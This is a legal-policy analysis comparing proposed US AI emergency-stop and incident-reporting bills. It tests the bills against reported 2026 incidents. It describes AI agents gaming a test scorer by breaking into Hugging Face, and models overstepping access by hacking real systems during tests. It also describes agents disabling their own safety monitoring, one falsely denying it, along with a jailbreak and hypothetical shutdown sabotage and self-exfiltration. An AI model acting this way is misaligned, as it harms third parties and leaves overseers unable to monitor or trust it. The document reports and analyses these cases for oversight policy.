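| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Beyer (D); Maloy (R) | Outline November 19, 2026 | Commerce | Emergency stop and pre-release block | Discussion draft |
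| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | December 3, 2026 | Commerce | Pre-release block | Introduced in the Senate |

### Coverage under the Kill Switch Act

The Kill Switch Act applies to "covered entities". To qualify as one, a company must operate a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one, and offer that technology to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism. The company and its affiliates must also have taken in a combined total of at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. A technology is covered only if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power.

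The Act covers only developers that meet both the revenue and computing thresholds, though some press reports connect the two with "or". The difference matters most for young companies. If either threshold were enough, a start-up that had spent $150 million on computing for its first model would be covered before it had any customers. Because both are required, it would not be covered until it also had large revenues.

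In another way, the definition is wider than the press coverage suggests, because a covered entity must *operate* the technology but need not have developed it. A cloud company that resells another firm's model, or a software company that builds a popular product on one, could meet the definition if it earned enough from the model. The Secretary could then send an emergency order to that company directly.

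The revenue test requires $500 million from "such technology", but the bill does not make clear whether this means a single model or all the covered models that a company operates. If each model had to bring in $500 million in the previous calendar year, the Act could not have applied to Fable 5 at any time in 2026, because Anthropic released the model in June 2026 and earned nothing from it in 2025. Under that reading, every developer's newest model would normally be exempt during its first months on the market.

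The sponsors are unlikely to have wanted this. A court would have good reason to count revenue from all of a company's covered models. The bill's definition of covered technology as an AI "system" gives some support to that reading, since a system might mean a long-running product whose underlying model changes from time to time. But a developer fighting an order would certainly argue for the narrower reading, which the drafters could rule out by adding a few words.

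The Kill Switch Act sets its computing threshold in dollars, so the amount of computing needed to reach it can change without an amendment. Suppose a rented chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and costs $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations, the figure in the FRONTIER Act, would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, which is above the threshold. If the price fell to $1.40 an hour, the same run would cost about $97 million and fall below it. The Kill Switch Act refers to the "prevailing market price" of cloud computing in the United States, as the Secretary determines it, but doesn't specify whether this is the price at the time of training or at the time of the decision.

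The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI capabilities that matter for national security, what the models can do, and how developers make the weights available. The bill sets no minimum or maximum for the revised thresholds, so those in the text are a starting point. It also exempts anyone who operates a model, or offers it to others, only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

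### Coverage under the Commerce bills

The July FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) or other substantial modification. A frontier developer is any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained or begun training such a model.

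Two higher tiers depend on revenue and AI spending, which the bill measures over the preceding 36 months and across a company's affiliates. A *large* frontier developer has more than $50 million in gross revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A *very large* one has more than $5 billion in gross revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and notify Commerce within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a risk-management framework, hire an outside auditor every year and register with Commerce. Very large developers would have to do all of this and also retain a licensed independent verification organization.

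Emergency orders apply to developers in every tier. Section 8 has no revenue or spending threshold, so a company that had trained one model above 10^26 operations and sold nothing could receive an order. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Franklin describes the bill as "focusing only on the handful of companies" at the leading edge. That description fits the bill's most expensive duties but not its emergency orders.

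The July bill drops the revenue floor that the June draft of the Great American AI Act set for its lowest tier of developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with state laws, notes that it required even an ordinary frontier developer to have more than $50 million in gross revenue. California's and New York's laws use revenue only to identify large developers. The change brings the bill closer to those laws and no longer excludes well-funded laboratories that lack revenue because they have no product yet.

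Commerce could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider advances in algorithms and hardware. Such advances let more small companies cross 10^26, which may be a reason to raise the threshold. But if they also let a dangerous model fall below it, Commerce would need a new law from Congress to respond. Homeland Security would have the flexibility to cover such a model under the Kill Switch Act, but companies would be less certain whether next year's rule will include them.

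The FRONTIER Act also contains a drafting error. Its definitions are numbered, but other parts of the bill refer to them by letter, so the computing threshold in paragraph 12 appears elsewhere as "subsection (l)". L is the twelfth letter, so the intended meaning is easy to work out, but the references will need correcting because the bill carries penalties.

The sponsors of SAFE and MONITOR have been much less specific publicly. Jacobs's office says SAFE applies to "frontier artificial intelligence" but gives no figure for computation, revenue or spending. Schiff's release describes MONITOR as covering the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development. Hashim and colleagues compare both bills with the FRONTIER Act in some detail but do not give a threshold for either. The threshold matters more in these bills than in an emergency-stop bill. A company that an emergency-stop bill covers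 by mistake may never notice, because most companies will never receive an order, but under SAFE or MONITOR it would face tests or an approval process with every new model.

### A model that never leaves the laboratory

Whether the Kill Switch Act covers a model like OpenAI's unreleased prototype also depends on what "such technology" means. If the test applies to each model separately, an internal prototype fails both parts of it, because the developer neither offers the model to third parties nor earns money from it. If the test applies to the company's covered models as a group, OpenAI qualifies through the products it sells, and the Secretary could order it to shut down the prototype as well.

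Under either reading, the bill does not cover a laboratory that sells nothing. A company could raise billions of dollars, train the most capable model in the world and use it only to design the next one, and it would not be a covered entity until it had customers. Homeland Security could try to include such a company through the yearly update, since the bill expressly allows the department to redefine the term. But the company would probably challenge in court any rule that dropped the requirement of third-party access altogether, because Congress wrote that requirement into the statute.

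The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders explicitly extend to "internal use", and a developer falls under the Act if it trains a model, even if it releases or sells nothing. Commerce would also be more likely to know that the model existed, because large developers would have to send it a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and incident reports would have to state whether an incident involved internal use.

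There is still some room for argument about whether Commerce could halt a training run. The definition of a frontier model covers one that "was trained", in the past tense, with more than 10^26 operations, so a model halfway through training may not be a frontier model yet. But its developer would already be a frontier developer, because it had "initiated" the training, and the section allows orders against development. Together, these provisions suggest that the drafters meant to let Commerce halt a training run, though they could have written it more plainly.

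Under SAFE, the government would test a model before its developer began using it internally. MONITOR, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, requires approval for release, so a developer that kept a model to itself would not need to apply.

### An open-weight model

A developer that only publishes a model's weights is probably outside the Kill Switch Act. The Act covers companies that provide access through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". With an interface or a hosted service, the customer sends requests to a model on the provider's computers. With a download, the user gets the model itself, so a download isn't much like either of them. The developer would also struggle to reach $500 million in revenue from something it gives away, unless it also sold a hosted version.

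The Act could instead cover a company that runs the downloaded model for paying customers, if its revenue from the technology were high enough. The company would then have to maintain a shutdown mechanism and obey an order even though it had no part in training the model, but its compliance would not affect anyone else's copy.

When Homeland Security updates the definitions, it must consider how developers make weights available, so it could later exempt open-weight developers more clearly or cover them. A strict rule for them might amount to a ban on publishing the weights of any covered model, because no developer can maintain a shutdown mechanism for copies that other people run. An agency could then impose such a ban under a bill that never mentions open-weight models by name.

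The FRONTIER Act is clearer about the developer's position. It defines "deploy" to include making a model available to others for copying or modification, which describes an open-weight release. It also lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a developer that first offered a model as a hosted service would have to publish a new report before or when it released the weights. The Secretary could forbid the release if he found an imminent catastrophic risk beforehand.

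The order would have less effect after the weights were released. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, it applies to later versions anyone makes by modifying the weights. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and other people who know about the order and act "in concert or participation" with them. Federal courts use nearly the same phrase for injunctions, and they do not usually apply it to people acting independently. A company that had downloaded the weights a month before the order and had no dealings with the developer would have a strong argument that it could keep using them.

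### A Chinese model on American servers

The Kill Switch Act makes no distinction by nationality. If a Chinese company rented servers in the United States and sold access to its model from there, the Act would apply to it on the same terms as to an American company. The Act would value the computing power used for training at American cloud prices, even if the company trained the model in China on cheaper machines. A Chinese model that needed less than $100 million of computing power on that measure would be outside the Act, however capable it was.

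The FRONTIER Act would cover the same company if its model exceeded 10^26 operations, because the definition of a frontier developer includes entities in foreign commerce. In either case, the American servers would be within the government's reach.

The case is harder when a Chinese developer publishes its model's weights and an American company downloads them and sells access from its own data center, perhaps without contacting the developer. The two bills then cover different companies. The Kill Switch Act applies to whoever operates the model and offers it to customers, so the American host could be a covered entity, but only if it met the $500 million test. A small hosting firm would not meet it, but a large cloud provider might, particularly if revenue from all the covered models it offers is counted together.

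The FRONTIER Act covers the company that trained the model, which in this case is in China. The Secretary could issue an order against that company, but the order would apply to the American host only if the host acted in concert with the developer. A host with a contract or a revenue-sharing deal might meet that condition, but one that had only downloaded free weights probably would not.

The American host could itself become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned the model before selling it. The FRONTIER Act adds the computation for fine-tuning to the computation for the original training, so a modified version of a frontier model is also a frontier model. The host might object that it had performed only a small fraction of the 10^26 operations itself, and the bill does not clearly resolve this. If the objection succeeded, Commerce could not use section 8 to stop an independent American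 host from running a dangerous Chinese model, which seems inconsistent with the bill's aim of addressing catastrophic risk.

### The dispute over open weights

The AI industry was arguing over limits on open-weight models before the autumn's Commerce proposals. In July 2026 Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI models run on, organized an open letter against such limits. According to Masnick (2026), writing for the technology blog Techdirt, the Trump administration was considering a ban or restrictions, and much of the interest in Washington was in Chinese models. OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories but signed within days, after people noticed their absence. Anthropic, which had never released an open-weight model, did not sign but maintained that it opposed a ban. Masnick accused the company in his headline of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good" rather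 than the models themselves.

SAFE would require models to meet federal safety standards before release. The objection is that this would end open-weight releases of frontier models without prohibiting them. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can remove those refusals through further training. If the standards required a model to remain safe after such tampering, a capable open-weight model might never pass.

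The bill's liability rules would also put pressure on developers that publish model weights, because they would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A company that has published its weights can't monitor or shut down the copies other people run, as it could if it hosted the model itself, but it could still face claims over them. Its insurers might object to a release even if the government approved it.

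The argument for applying the testing requirement to open-weight models is that nobody can recall published weights, so an emergency order is close to useless against them and a test before release is the government's only chance to prevent harm. The requirement would also apply only to frontier models, so developers could still publish smaller ones if the final bill sets its threshold high enough. This is a reasonable argument for testing open-weight models carefully, but it does not show that any of them could pass.

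SAFE's sponsors did not address open-weight models in their November announcement. Their closest remarks were Jacobs's assurance that the emergency authority would be targeted, which concerns a different part of the bill, and Beyer's invitation to send comments. How much the bill would restrict open-weight releases depends largely on whether developers must account for copies altered by others in their safety tests and whether they are liable for those copies in court.

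## What must happen before an order can be issued

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The July version of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce issue an order before any incident, if the Secretary finds that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

Some press coverage blurs this difference. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the Kill Switch Act as a power over systems "deemed capable" of catastrophic harm, and *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article on Lieu's website, describes it as a power over systems that "could cause catastrophic harm". Both descriptions fit the FRONTIER Act better. The Kill Switch Act mentions "credible risk" only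 in its instructions for the rules on shutdown capability. Homeland Security would have to consider requiring developers to be able to respond in steps, from slowing a model down to switching it off, when evidence suggests that a covered incident may be coming. It could not order a developer to take any of those steps until an incident had occurred.

### Covered incidents

The Kill Switch Act recognizes four kinds of covered incident:

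- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment, by the system, of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

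None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming or other structured testing.

The bill makes the government wait for an event before acting, but only the clause on deaths and damage requires the event to cause harm. Homeland Security could act against a system that had hidden something from its monitors and hurt nobody.

The sabotage clause does not specify who must be responsible, so it would apparently cover an engineer who disobeyed an instruction to shut a model down, or a hacker who blocked the shutdown, as well as the model itself. But the clause applies only if someone has already given the instruction. If a model copied itself to outside servers to avoid a shutdown that nobody had yet ordered, Homeland Security would have to rely on a different clause.

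The clause on deaths and damage fits accidents, such as an AI agent disabling a hospital network by mistake, better than deliberate misuse. Suppose a terrorist uses a model's advice on making a poison to kill 30 people. The model's conduct was probably unintended, because the developer did not intend it to give that advice. But the terrorist's own acts came between the advice and the deaths, so a court might find that he, rather than the model, caused them.

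Loss of control is the broadest of the four. Its definition lists several examples: disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without authorization, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorized access to the system's own weights. Because "including" introduces the list, the examples do not limit the definition, which also covers a system that pursues an unintended goal in a trivial setting. Read literally, the bill would allow an emergency order if a company told a coding agent to make a program pass its tests and the agent deleted the tests that the program failed.

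### Imminent catastrophic risk

The trigger in the FRONTIER Act is an imminent catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident.

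The model must also contribute to the harm by one of three routes:

- It helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, and that help is not publicly available.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

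The bill excludes lawful federal activity, so the Secretary could not issue an order over the military's lawful use of a model. It also excludes information that anyone could find in a similar form without an AI model.

These figures are higher than the Kill Switch Act's, but the two bills measure different things. The FRONTIER Act counts serious injuries, so a chemical leak that badly injured 60 people and killed none would reach its casualty figure but not the Kill Switch Act's. The bills also measure financial harm differently. If an AI agent took a payment network offline for two days and merchants lost $2 billion in sales, that would be economic damage, but it is less clear that it would be a loss of property under the FRONTIER Act, which defines property to include intangible property but not a fall in the value of shares. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's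 office gives the casualty figure as "50+", but under the bill's wording exactly 50 deaths or injuries would not be enough.

The single-incident requirement excludes harm that builds up slowly. If a model defrauded a million people of $1,100 each over a year, the total would pass $1 billion, but the developer could say that each fraud was a separate incident. The Kill Switch Act has no such requirement, and Homeland Security could argue that a pattern of conduct should be counted as a whole.

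The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than its ordinary meaning, "about to happen", suggests. The bill applies "present or impending" to the risk, and a risk can be present even if the harm is years away. If a model gave useful advice on a pathogen that would take two years to make, the Secretary could call that a present risk. The developer would object that the section deals with emergencies, and that this reading makes "imminent" almost redundant. A court might well agree, but the drafters could remove the doubt by requiring the harm itself to be impending.

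The bill also sets no minimum probability. "Foreseeable and material" could describe a one-in-ten chance of disaster or, if the disaster were bad enough, a one-in-a-thousand chance. An attack that would kill 1,000 people has an expected death toll of 100 at the higher probability and one at the lower, and the Secretary would have to decide whether both risks are material.

### Triggers in the autumn proposals

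In a press release, the office of Sara Jacobs, SAFE's sponsor, described the trigger for its emergency power as "a serious and immediate danger", without giving a casualty figure. If the final text uses similar words, "immediate" could restrict the Commerce Secretary more than "present or impending" does.

SAFE sets a lower bar for blocking a release. According to Hashim and colleagues, the model need only seem unacceptably dangerous. The lower bar makes sense because a mistaken block usually does less harm than a mistaken emergency order.

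The MONITOR Act would require approval, so a regulator could leave a model unapproved merely because it was unsure about it, whereas under either July bill the government would have to establish something before it could act.

In October 2026 Anthropic proposed a narrower trigger in a confidential draft bill, which it had given to members of Congress and Politico obtained. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damages. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. The casualty and damage figures match the FRONTIER Act's, but fewer kinds of risk qualify. The FRONTIER Act's weapons provision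 would cover a model that helped someone make a nerve agent, but Anthropic's draft apparently would not. Politico noted that the language mirrors California's AI laws.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Although the bill gives the government a power, its "only if" wording restricts when that power can be used, and officials who now improvise would lose some of their room to do so. Anthropic, which had an obvious reason to want a limit after the June export controls, confirmed the draft and defended its contents as "sensible policies".

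### How the government would learn of a danger

Both July bills require developers to report certain events, because an agency can't respond to an incident it doesn't know about and most of the evidence would be in the developer's own systems. Nathaniel Moran, the Kill Switch Act's Republican sponsor, also wrote a bill devoted to reporting, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Its text dates from June 23, about three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

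| Bill | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | Covered entity | Covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it | Homeland Security | $2 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after having grounds for a reasonable belief that it occurred | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | $1 million a day |
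| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovery | Law enforcement | $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organization | Imminent catastrophic risk at a very large developer | 72 hours after its determination | Secretary of Commerce | Loss of license |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developer of a covered model | Reportable activity | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | Secretary of Commerce | $2 million a day |

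The Kill Switch Act gives developers fifteen days after noticing a loss of control to report it to the government, which is a long time for a bill about emergencies. The bill partly makes up for this by letting Homeland Security find out for itself, including through subpoenas and investigations. The FRONTIER Act has faster deadlines but gives Commerce no subpoena power.

A critical safety incident under the FRONTIER Act is any of four events: unauthorized access to, modification of, or theft of a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred; loss of control of the model; or the model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The bill does not define loss of control, although a developer could owe up to $1 million a day for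 failing to report it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers must report a much broader range of incidents than would justify an order. A developer that lost control of a model for an hour, with no harm done, would have to report the incident within 72 hours, but the Secretary could not restrict the model without finding an imminent catastrophic risk. This lets the Commerce Department learn from small failures without treating each one as an emergency.

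The 24-hour report goes to a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction over the incident, and neither the developer nor that agency has to pass it to Commerce on the same day. In the most urgent cases, that agency could learn of a danger two days before Commerce, the only department that could issue an order. The bill requires the Under Secretary to review the reports that developers send, but not to pass them on to the Secretary.

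If an independent verification organization (a private assessor) determines that a developer's poor precautions create an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. The 72 hours begin when the organization makes that determination, so it could spend weeks reaching one and still comply. The Secretary does not have to respond to the referral.

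Only very large developers would have to hire these organizations. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable license to hire an assessor. The Secretary's power to issue orders has no such delay, so it might operate without any referrals for perhaps the first year and a half. Referrals would never be compulsory for smaller developers. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's draft also gives evaluators 72 hours from the end of their assessment to tell Commerce about an imminent risk.

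Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act has the broadest scope. Developers would have to report attempts by a model to evade oversight, deceive operators or resist shutdown. They would also have to report dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to greatly help someone attack critical infrastructure or build a weapon, even if nobody had used them. The bill also covers near misses, when serious harm was likely and only luck or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it. The Commerce Department would first have 180 days to decide which models and developers to cover.

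To encourage candor, the bill bars litigants from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and bars governments from using its contents to regulate or punish that developer. An exception lets agencies use reports to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety, which should cover emergency orders. Without the exception, an agency might learn of a danger from a report but be unable to act on it. The government would still need independent evidence to fine the developer later for the conduct described in the report.

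OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. Counting from that date, its reports would have been due only after the public already knew, on July 23 under the FRONTIER Act, July 27 under Moran's bill and August 4 under the Kill Switch Act.

The June 27 warning matters more. OpenAI let its evaluation continue after receiving it. If the activity behind the warning was reportable, the FRONTIER Act's reporting deadline would have been June 30 and Moran's July 4, both before the core of the attack began on July 8. The Kill Switch Act's deadline would have been July 12, while the attack was at its peak. An early report might not have led anyone to stop the evaluation, but it would have given an official outside the company a chance to ask about it.

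### The Hugging Face intrusion

The testing exclusion would mostly determine whether the Kill Switch Act allowed an order in July, because the intrusion began in an OpenAI evaluation. The models left the controlled environment that red-teaming requires when they entered Hugging Face's servers. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define or limit to a controlled environment. OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was still running during the intrusion. Homeland Security could reply that conduct is "outside" a test once it reaches a company that never agreed to take part.

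If Homeland Security won that argument, it would still need one of the four kinds of incident. The break-in does not appear to meet the harm threshold, since the agents accessed a limited set of internal data and some credentials. Loss of control is the best candidate. METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how to trick the scorer, which OpenAI did not intend. But OpenAI's lawyers might argue that the agents' goal was a high score on the test, which the company did intend them to aim for. The bill does not make clear how to treat a system that pursues an intended goal by forbidden means, though much of the misbehavior AI companies reported in 2026 was of this kind.

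Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluation would matter less because the definition of catastrophic risk has no exclusion for testing. The agents' conduct fits two of the ways to meet that definition, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. It is uncertain whether the potential harm was large enough. The Secretary would have had to find a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face distributes models and datasets to many users, so the Secretary could have cited the damage that tampering might cause downstream, but the company found no tampering with its public files.

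The bills also differ on when an order could have been issued. The Secretary of Commerce could have called the risk present while the attack continued, but that would have been much harder to justify once OpenAI had deactivated the prototype. The Kill Switch Act requires only that an incident has occurred, so Homeland Security could still have issued an order afterward, for example to keep the model offline during an investigation.

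The intrusion would almost certainly have been reportable under the FRONTIER Act as a loss of control, since only the deception clause has an exception for evaluations. Moran's bill excludes behavior that appears solely because an evaluation was designed to elicit it and that gives no sign of what the model would do in ordinary use. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to see whether the agents would escape and attack a real company, so it would probably have had to report under that bill too.

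### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company said in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

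These were structured tests in any ordinary sense, so the Kill Switch Act's exclusion would be harder to overcome than in the Hugging Face case. Homeland Security's best argument would again be that a test environment with an accidental internet connection is not controlled. Even if that argument succeeded, the department might fail to show a loss of control. The models had been told to break into computers and did so, but they were wrong about whether the computers were real. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but recklessly pursuing an assigned task is not obviously the same as pursuing an unintended goal. The concealment clause would not help the department, since Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

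Under the FRONTIER Act, the argument about goals would not matter, because the second route requires only a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The route about evading control fits less well because the models used a connection that people had left open. The case for an order would then depend on how much damage the Secretary could reasonably foresee. A malicious package in a public repository could spread to any software that uses it, so the foreseeable damage might change from hour to hour with the number of downloads. If few people had downloaded the package and the repository had removed it, an order would be hard to defend.

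It is less certain that Anthropic would have had to report these events to Commerce. Nobody stole weights or found deception. Whether the company had lost control of its models depends on a term the bill does not define. Moran's bill expressly covers attempts to gain unauthorized access to systems, but Anthropic had designed the tests to elicit hacking. The company would have had to report if the behavior suggested that the models might do the same in deployment, and its own finding of recklessness suggests they might.

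### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

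If the agents were doing ordinary work rather than being tested, this case fits the Kill Switch Act best of the three, although it did the least damage. The bill's examples of loss of control include subverting a monitoring mechanism and changing safety restrictions without authorization. OpenAI could object that the agents apparently believed they had permission, but the bill requires authorization from the developer or operator, and a system's mistaken belief does not amount to that. A stronger objection is that the examples only illustrate the pursuit of an unintended goal. If an agent switched off a monitor to finish its assigned job, it was arguably pursuing the goal OpenAI intended.

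The false denial might count as concealment, but the bill covers concealment from "a monitoring or shutdown mechanism", so a lie to an employee fits only if the employee's questioning is such a mechanism. The clause would apply more naturally to weakening the monitor, since that could hide later actions from it.

An order under the FRONTIER Act looks unavailable, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests a mass-casualty event or $1 billion in damage. The Act might not even require a report. Deception is reportable only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and OpenAI could argue that two cases of over-persistence do not. Under Moran's bill, the attempt to get around safeguards would probably be enough on its own.

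### The June jailbreak

The two bills would also have treated the government's June dispute with Anthropic differently. Fable 5 wrote the exploit code that Amazon's researchers wanted, but it didn't conceal anything or resist being shut down, and nobody reported deaths or damage. Homeland Security would therefore have had no covered incident, even if it accepted the administration's account of the danger.

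Commerce could at least have made an argument under the FRONTIER Act, whose weapons route includes cyber weapons. Anthropic's main defense was that other AI models could do the same thing. That defense might fail because the bill's exclusion for public information requires a source "other than a foundation model", and the other AI models are foundation models. Anthropic could answer that the weapons route requires help that is "not publicly available", and that anyone could get this help from a rival's product. The Secretary would still have had to show that such a jailbreak created a material risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties.

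### The case for and against each trigger

Critics can argue that an after-the-fact trigger comes too late for the worst dangers. If a laboratory discovered that its model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, the Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security no power to keep the model off the market, because a dangerous ability is not an incident. Most of the bill's triggers concern systems that misbehave, but this model would be doing what its user asked. An order issued after an outbreak could only prevent further attacks.

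The argument for waiting until an event has occurred is that events are easier to verify than forecasts. A court can examine logs to determine whether a system interfered with a shutdown instruction. Officials would therefore find it harder to use speculative dangers to shut down a company they disliked. This protection is real under the clauses on sabotage and harm but much weaker for loss of control, because large developers run so many agents that an official looking for an unintended goal could usually find one.

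Acting on a forecast can prevent harm, but the forecast depends on the judgment of the person making it. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to explain the facts and reasons behind a finding in writing, which Lutnick did not have to do in June. It also requires a technical assessment, but only if the Secretary has published methods for one. The Act does not require the Secretary to publish methods, so a department that never did would face a lighter burden than one that had. For a short-term provisional order, the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination and can skip the assessment. Requiring Commerce to publish its methods by a fixed date would close most of this gap.

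Officials may also be too cautious to issue an order. Evidence of a coming disaster is usually incomplete, and a Secretary who shut down a popular model would have to defend a prediction that the shutdown might have kept from coming true. The high thresholds make an order even harder to justify. AI models attacked outside systems in both the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, but the Secretary would still have struggled to connect those attacks to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. In such cases, the FRONTIER Act works better as a reporting law than as an emergency-stop law.

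The Kill Switch Act, by contrast, defines loss of control so broadly that the deleted software tests would count as a covered incident, and so might many ordinary errors by AI agents. Homeland Security could ignore trivial cases or respond mildly, because the bill makes orders optional and requires them to be proportionate. But developers would have to report covered incidents. A developer that took the definition literally might file thousands of reports on minor misbehavior, and officials could miss the serious ones among them. If it instead used its own judgment about what to report, it would risk fines of up to $2 million a day, although it would not be penalized for minor violations it corrected within 30 days of discovering them.

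If Congress narrowed the definition of loss of control to require serious harm, Homeland Security could no longer act on early signs such as a disabled monitor. A better limit would be the one in the FRONTIER Act's deception clause, which covers behavior that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe even if nothing has gone wrong yet. That limit would exclude the deleted tests, though reasonable people could still disagree about OpenAI's October cases.

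The testing exclusion needs a different repair. Without any exclusion, a company that provoked its models into deceptive behavior to study it would create a covered incident each time it succeeded, and might stop running such tests. But the current wording may also excuse a model that leaves the test and attacks someone else's computers. Moran's reporting bill comes closer to a sensible rule by excluding only the behavior that a test was designed to elicit. He could add similar wording to the Kill Switch Act, along with a sentence stating that no test extends to the systems of a company that has not agreed to it.

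## What an order can require and whether it could be carried out

Once Homeland Security has consulted the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and found a covered incident, the Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary order the developer to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The bill names four actions that an order may include:

- suspending a particular account, user or pattern of use
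- ending users' access to the model
- stopping inference
- shutting the system down

Suspending accounts suits misuse by a few people. If one customer's agents had attacked a power company, the developer could cut off that customer and keep serving everyone else. Ending all outside access would still let the developer's own researchers run the model, while stopping inference would prevent them from running it too. The bill does not define shutting down, but the term presumably also covers the software around the model, such as the tools and scheduled tasks through which an agent acts.

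Because an order "may include" these actions, Homeland Security could also order something else, such as a cap on use. Its power to halt training is less clear. All four listed actions concern running a model or giving people access to it, and courts often read a general word in light of the examples beside it. A developer could reasonably argue that the Secretary cannot stop it from training the model further.

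The developer must also do three things "as soon as practicable" after receiving an order. It must preserve the weights and the telemetry (the records a system automatically keeps of its own operation), tell operators and users, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.

Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators and lets the developer restore the model later. It also leaves a dangerous model in storage, where someone could steal it or start it again. The bill does not require the developer to encrypt the weights or restrict access to them, though Homeland Security could probably require that in the order. OpenAI chose to protect its prototype's weights this way in July.

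Once the developer confirms that it has complied, the Department of Homeland Security must verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Without that confirmation, the duty to verify does not begin, and the department would have to rely on its general powers to investigate and issue subpoenas. Anyone can check whether a public service has stopped by trying to use it. Confirming that nobody is running the model inside the company is much harder, because inspectors would depend largely on the company's own logs, and a copy of the weights could be running on machines they did not know about.

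### Suspensions and restrictions by Commerce

An order under the FRONTIER Act takes effect when the Commerce Department serves it on the developer, and it must include a timeline for compliance. It can suspend or restrict all or part of the development, deployment or internal use of a model. The Secretary can limit the order to particular people, purposes or channels of access, or make it depend on whether specified safeguards are in place.

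That last option could have been useful in June if the Secretary had been able to show an imminent catastrophic risk. He could have barred Anthropic from offering Fable 5 without a safeguard against the technique in Amazon's report and left the company to decide how quickly to build one. Its other models would have been unaffected, as they were in June.

A narrow order works only if the developer can apply it narrowly. In June, Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so everyone lost access. The FRONTIER Act would let an order single out "categories of persons", so it would also allow an order against foreign users only, and everyone might lose access again.

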